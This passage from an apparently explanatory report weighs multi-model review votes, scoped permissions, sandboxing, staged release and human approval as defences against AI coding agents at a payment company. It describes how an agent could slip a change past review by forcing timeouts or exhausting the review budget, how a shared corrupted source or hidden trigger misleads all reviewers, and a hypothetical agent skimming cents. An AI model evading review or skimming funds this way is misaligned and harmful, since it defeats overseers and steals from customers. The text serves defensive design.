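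That service also lets a change proceed if a review fails or times out, and it skips reviews once the customer reaches its monthly spending limit. This is reasonable for a tool that only gives advice, but in the payment company's design a missing vote must count as a refusal. Otherwise an agent could get a change through by making the reviews time out, or by submitting enough changes to use up the budget.

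### Cost and delay

According to the same manual, a review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes 20 minutes. Suppose each of the company's reviewers costs as much and a typical change goes through three versions:

| Illustrative cost of one change | One reviewer | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews (three versions) | 3 | 15 |
| Model calls, at 30 per review | 90 | 450 |
| Price | $45–75 | $225–375 |
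| Review time, with reviewers working in parallel | About 1 hour | Slightly over 1 hour |

At 200 changes a week, five reviewers per change would cost $45,000 to $75,000 a week. If only 20 of the changes affect code that handles money, the company could use five reviewers for each of those and one for each of the rest, at $12,600 to $21,000 a week. Ordinary software should assign the reviewers based on which files each change touches, and the remaining code should have no permission to move money.

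Staff also have to examine the good changes that the reviewers block. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2 percent of good changes, the four-of-five rule blocks fewer than one of 200 a week. If each flags 13 percent, the rule blocks 26, while requiring unanimous approval blocks 100. At half an hour per change, staff would spend 13 hours a week under the four-of-five rule and 50 under unanimity.

Some other defences add far less overhead than voting. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, estimates that checking a short-lived permission adds under 2 milliseconds to an action, and that running a tool in its own small virtual machine adds 35 to 50 milliseconds. Neither needs extra model calls, whereas voting multiplies the calls by the number of reviewers. The company should adopt these measures everywhere and reserve voting for changes that could do serious damage.

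### Independence assumptions as claims to check

Reviewers that are different models can still rely on the same information. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a copy of the ledger that it says nobody uses, and all five reviewers check the same faulty monitoring page, which shows no activity. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulates this kind of failure with a two-of-three vote. When all three reviewers used one corrupted source, they approved 97 percent of unsafe changes, whether they were copies of one model or three different models. With separate sources, they approved 7 percent. The simulation uses assumed error rates, so these figures illustrate how sharing a source affects the vote and don't measure real models.

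They also prove that adding reviewers without requiring more approvals can't increase the number of faults needed to produce a wrong vote. To raise the number of faults needed, the company has to separate the sources or require more approvals.

| Claim | Evidence | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer misses at most 5% of harmful changes | Trials on real past faults. Mahmud found lower rates, Chen and colleagues much higher ones | Replace the reviewer, or send that kind of change to a person |
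| All five miss the same harmful change at most 1% of the time | The same trials. Five models found nothing in 19 of 150 samples in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* | Add a different kind of check, not more reviewers |
| No single source can mislead four reviewers | A map of the files, tools and instructions each reviewer uses | Separate the sources, and have a person approve until then |
| No two reviewers share a base model or learned from each other's output | Developers' disclosures, and the experiments on traits that pass between models | Treat related reviewers as one and replace the extras |
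| At most one reviewer is compromised at a time | Logged votes and planted test changes | Stop releases, cancel credentials and restore every session |
| No person or account controls four key shares | Access records, and a drill in which staff try to collect four | Move the shares to other administrators and refresh them |
| False alarms are independent and affect 2% of good changes | Votes on changes that later prove sound | Expect more delay, and send blocked changes to a person |

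The company should count joint misses directly instead of estimating them from pairs of reviewers. As with the sample of approved patches, it needs about 300 harmful test changes without a joint miss to be 95 percent confident that the joint miss rate is below 1 percent. It should base these test changes on real past faults. On the same hardware designs, Mahmud's models missed 28 of 504 real faults but 9 of 504 artificial ones.

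Developers often won't disclose what they trained a model on. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule, an auditor can't claim independence from a system on the basis of undisclosed components, and the company should apply this rule to its reviewers. The number of compromised reviewers can also change after the company has checked it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the number can grow as planted instructions spread between agents or as a compromised supplier's update takes effect.

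No trial can rule out a hidden trigger that the reviewers share, so for any release that could do unacceptable damage, the design should assume that they share one.

### Measures that need no independence

Withholding a permission protects the company even if every model is misaligned. Mostafavi recommends permissions that cover one operation with fixed limits and expire in under a minute. The refund limits suggested earlier, a recorded account and a maximum amount, are fixed limits of this kind as long as the coding agents can't change them.

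Ordinary tests can catch the theft of leftover cents without judging the code's purpose. For every transaction, a test can check that each cent taken from a customer arrives in an account named in that transaction. As an illustration, if such tests caught 70 percent of the harmful changes the reviewers let through, the 1 percent floor would fall to 0.3 percent. Adding four more reviewers instead would hardly change the floor. The 70 percent has to refer to changes the reviewers missed, because tests that catch only what the reviewers also catch add nothing.

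Staff should write these rules themselves. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which language models wrote tests that focused on errors typical of such models and neglected others.

The company can also make changes easy to reverse. Suppose the service handles a million transactions a day and the bad code takes half a cent from each, or $5,000 a day. If the company releases the code to everyone and notices after a month that money is missing, it loses $150,000. If it first applies the code to 1 percent of transactions for two days and compares the ledger with the banks' records, it loses $100. Code that starts taking money only after the full release would pass this trial, so the company has to keep comparing the records every day. Holding payments to new accounts for 24 hours gives staff time to cancel them.

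A person should approve the few steps that can't be reversed, such as deleting ledger records or making a large payment to an outside account. Replacing the gate or the release key should also need approval, because it removes the protection for everything that follows. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre issued with five partner agencies, also calls for human approval of high-impact actions, along with strict limits on privileges and gradual deployment, according to Digital Watch's summary.

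These approvals have to stay rare. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that many code changes got only a quick skim from busy developers, and that the share with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after Anthropic introduced AI review. Humans there still decide whether to approve each change. At the payment company, a person who had to approve all 200 changes in a 40-hour week would have 12 minutes for each. With two irreversible steps a week, the same person can spend a morning on each, reading the actual files and replaying the transactions.
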